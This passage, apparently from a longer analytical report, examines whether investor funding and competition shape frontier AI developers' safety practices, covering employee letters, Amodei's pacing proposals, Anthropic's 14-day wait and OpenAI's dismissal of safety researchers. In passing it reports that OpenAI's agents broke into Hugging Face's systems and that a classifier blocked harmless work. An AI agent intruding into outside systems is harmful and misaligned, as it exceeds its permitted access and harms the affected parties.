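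Anthropic and OpenAI, the two American developers that depend most on outside investors, averaged 2.47, compared with about 1.67 for Google DeepMind and Meta, which draw on other profitable businesses. If investor money generally weakened safety practices, one might expect the first pair to average lower.

But four companies are too few to settle the question. If funding had nothing to do with safety, the two investor-funded companies would still take the top two places about one time in six. The result also depends heavily on the classification of xAI, which joined SpaceX only four months before the evidence cutoff. Counting xAI as a company with a parent widens the gap between the two groups from 0.8 points to 1.14, while counting it as dependent on investors narrows the gap to 0.2.

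The companies also differ in ways that matter more than their funding. Anthropic describes itself as having started as a safety research laboratory, so it might have scored well whoever funded it. A developer that has to persuade investors and business customers may also publish more about safety, which raises its score on the index. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. None of the index's 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on safety.

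Following one company over time would avoid some of these problems, but the best example, xAI, is hard to interpret. It gained a richer owner in February 2026, and its grade fell from a D in the previous edition to an F. But this was also the first time it didn't return the survey, so the reviewers had less information about it. Anthropic stayed at C+, but evidence collection ended more than five months before its listing, so the grade can't show the listing's effect.

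### How sales and investment pay for safety work

Capital and sales also fund safety research, which often requires many chips and access to the most capable models. OpenAI's disbanded safety team had to drop its more ambitious ideas because it had too few chips. Without revenue, a developer would eventually have no frontier model to study.

Anthropic could afford more safety work. Mowshowitz reports that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. An extra $1 billion a year for safety would have used less than 1% of the cash it held before its listing. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge also depends on investment, since most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

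A developer that raises more money can spend more on safety, but its managers may not choose to. OpenAI was growing quickly when it turned down its alignment team's requests for chips. When chips are scarce, a safety team also competes for them with products that bring in immediate revenue. A rich developer can therefore have an underfunded safety team, and an outsider would need to see how the company allocates its compute, as well as how much it has raised, to know this.

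Business customers give developers another reason to spend on safety. A company that uses a model to write software or answer customers wants it to follow instructions, protect confidential information and avoid inventing facts, and formal theory predicts that such buyers will pay for fewer accidents. Some of this safety work also prevents larger harms. A model that reliably follows its operator's instructions is less likely to delete a company's files, and may also be less likely to act against its developer.

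Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. A bank gains little from a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a biological weapon, and it loses if the filter also blocks harmless work, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. Mowshowitz also lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter. Storing customers' requests can help a developer detect misuse, but many businesses don't want their data stored.

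Developers also pay for outside evaluations, which can make the evaluators less independent. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay evaluators. An evaluator that earns most of its income from developers may hesitate to publish a damaging result. To address this, Anthropic's 2026 policy states that its outside reviewers may not hold a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. Governments or foundations could pay evaluators instead, but developers would still decide how much access to give them unless a law required access.

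## What insiders and experts report

Insiders at frontier developers can see things that contracts and safety reports leave out, such as why a manager chose a launch date or refused a request for chips. They also have their own interests. Many hold shares, some have just resigned or lost their jobs, and executives are explaining their own decisions. Their statements deserve the most weight when they go against the speaker's interest or when someone with a different interest confirms them.

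### The employees' letters

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories warn that automated AI research could improve models faster than people learn to understand or control them. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

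They say companies and countries are each under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Their statement doesn't mention investors, lenders or compute contracts.

Some of the signatories could slow their own companies down, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore closer to an industry position than to whistleblowing. It is good evidence that senior people at rival companies think competition determines how fast they move, but weaker evidence that they cannot slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it but added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

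An earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), had only 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and asked to be able to criticise their employers without retaliation. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI a month earlier, complaining that products had taken priority over safety. In 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee, alongside OpenAI's chief scientist.

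The 2026 letter has far more signatories than the 2024 letter, and much more senior ones, but they ask less of the companies. The 2024 signatories blamed their employers' incentives and wanted them to change, while the 2026 signatories blame a race that no one can leave on their own and address their request to the government.

### What the executives propose

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can push developers to compete by lowering their safety standards. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on safety.

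Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is the obvious difficulty, since rivals that agree to delay products can look like a cartel.

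The other large developers responded quickly. The four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI business, reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all agreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, did not.

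ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that safety measures "have significant costs" but that slower progress would be worth it. He also said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five parts:

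- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release.
- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
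- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match.

He rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. During that time it will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against investor pressure, but this is the reporter's interpretation. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen.

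The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h would be more accurate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI can improve itself. The six waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

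Research would be delayed by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can carry on without the new model. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if researchers lost all of that help for 14 days, they would fall only about a week behind. The delay would grow as models do more of the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same 14 days would set Anthropic back by almost 13 days.

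The two waits may also apply to different models. Anthropic's covers every model that advances the frontier, while the proposed law would cover only those that are significantly more capable. If a company trained four models in a year that all advanced the frontier, but only one was significantly more capable, it would wait a total of 56 days under Anthropic's rule and 60 to 90 days under the law.

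Anthropic's other measures take more time and staff. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is probably the delay it mentioned in its prospectus. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. That is at least 2% of its workforce and a larger share of its technical staff.

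These actions are better evidence than the essays because Anthropic had to give something up to take them. It took them within weeks of its stock-market listing and with about $900 billion of compute commitments, so neither the listing nor the commitments prevented it from holding models back. But it can keep selling its existing models during the pause in releases, and nobody yet knows how long the pause will last.

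The company's shares were up about 8% at $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, after dipping below the $83 offer price the week before. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may react very differently if the pause lets a rival take customers.

### Whether the rules would protect the companies that want them

Critics suspect the executives of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has pressed this objection hardest. He argues that the companies can slow down without Washington's permission if they think they are moving too fast (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He wants to discipline developers through liability for faulty products rather than through a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

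Some critics who favour regulation share part of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design.

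Amodei's outline answers some of this. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not cover a small start-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei also says complying with the new law should not protect a developer from liability. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

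The rules could still favour the largest companies. If testing and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year, a newcomer with $1 billion of revenue would spend 5% of it, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. The effect of the waiting period depends on which models it covers. If it covered only models stronger than anything already in use, the leader would wait while its rivals caught up. Applying it to every developer's new models would slow everyone down, and the leader could keep its lead.

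Sacks is right that a developer can slow down alone, as Anthropic has since shown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. But a company that can slow down a little alone may not be able to slow down a lot. Race models suggest that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Liability also falls short, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

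### What people blame

| Statement | Who made it | What they blame |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation statement, May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI's preference for new products |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees | Companies' financial incentives |
| Accounts of short testing windows, 2024–2025 | Anonymous staff and testers | A fixed launch date, and competition |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees and executives | Competition between companies and countries |
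| Essays, September and November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Commercial incentives and competition |
| Post after his dismissal, October 2026 | Mikita Balesni | OpenAI's near-term corporate interests |

Executives mostly blame competition, while people who left OpenAI in a dispute mostly blame OpenAI. Each group has an interest in its own explanation, but both could be true, since a company can face strong rivals and still have some choice over when it releases models and what it spends on safety.

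None of these people blames a particular investor, lender or compute contract. Journalists make that connection. Reuters mentions investor pressure, and the Associated Press story that ABC News carried includes profit and the planned stock-market listings among the obstacles to a slowdown. Axios cites the enormous cost of building data centres.

Few insiders see the financing, so their silence on this point is only weak evidence that finance doesn't matter. A safety researcher knows that testing ended on a Friday, but probably not whether the finance department had told investors to expect a launch the next week. Staff accounts are therefore more reliable about what happened than about the reasons for it.

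People describe governments as both hastening and delaying releases. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July letter, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. OpenAI is the second developer that has had to change a release because of the US government. No public account describes a developer having to do so because of an investor or lender.

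Outside experts also see a conflict between speed and safety. The *International AI Safety Report* describes one, but it is based on a review of research, not a poll of its contributors, so it doesn't rank competition against other causes. The best-known surveys of AI researchers measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, which doesn't show whether rivals, investors or something else would hurry developers into one.

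A useful survey would make respondents divide 100 points between rivals, investors, compute bills, governments and founders' ambitions, by how much each influences release and safety decisions. This would reveal much more than asking whether commercial pressure increases risk, since almost everyone might agree that it does. The choice of respondents would matter as much as the question, because a survey of only finance staff, who know the contracts, or only safety staff, who know the tests, would miss much of the explanation.

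### How far to trust them

Current employees often own shares in their companies. A slowdown at one company alone could reduce the value of its shares, while a slowdown that binds every company would reduce it much less. Employees who own shares therefore have a financial reason to prefer a slowdown that binds every company, which is what the July letter requests. But they would probably make more money, at least in the short term, by not warning anyone, so greed does not easily explain the warning.

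People who resign in protest are a self-selected sample of employees. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives" in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If 50 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left in this way, the public would hear 50 alarming accounts and very little from the other 99%.

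However, Coxon's account has unusual support from someone who still worked at Anthropic and had little to gain by agreeing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger confirmed the danger but did not attribute it to a financial cause.

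Executives benefit from blaming the market because doing so makes their own choices look unavoidable. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true in some cases and not in others, and that in some cases circumstances forced Anthropic to act as it did. Outsiders can check such a claim only when Anthropic discloses what it gave up and when, as it has with the six-week delay.

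Testimony from inside OpenAI may now be harder to get. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

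The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He did not link the dismissals to an investor, a contract or a launch.

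OpenAI has not published the details that would show who is right. It may have had good grounds for the dismissals under its confidentiality rules and still have frightened other employees. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Staff who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed may have fewer of them, and much of what the public knows about testing times comes from evaluators and staff who talked. If complaints about rushed tests at OpenAI become rarer in 2027, the tests may have improved, or fewer people may dare to complain.
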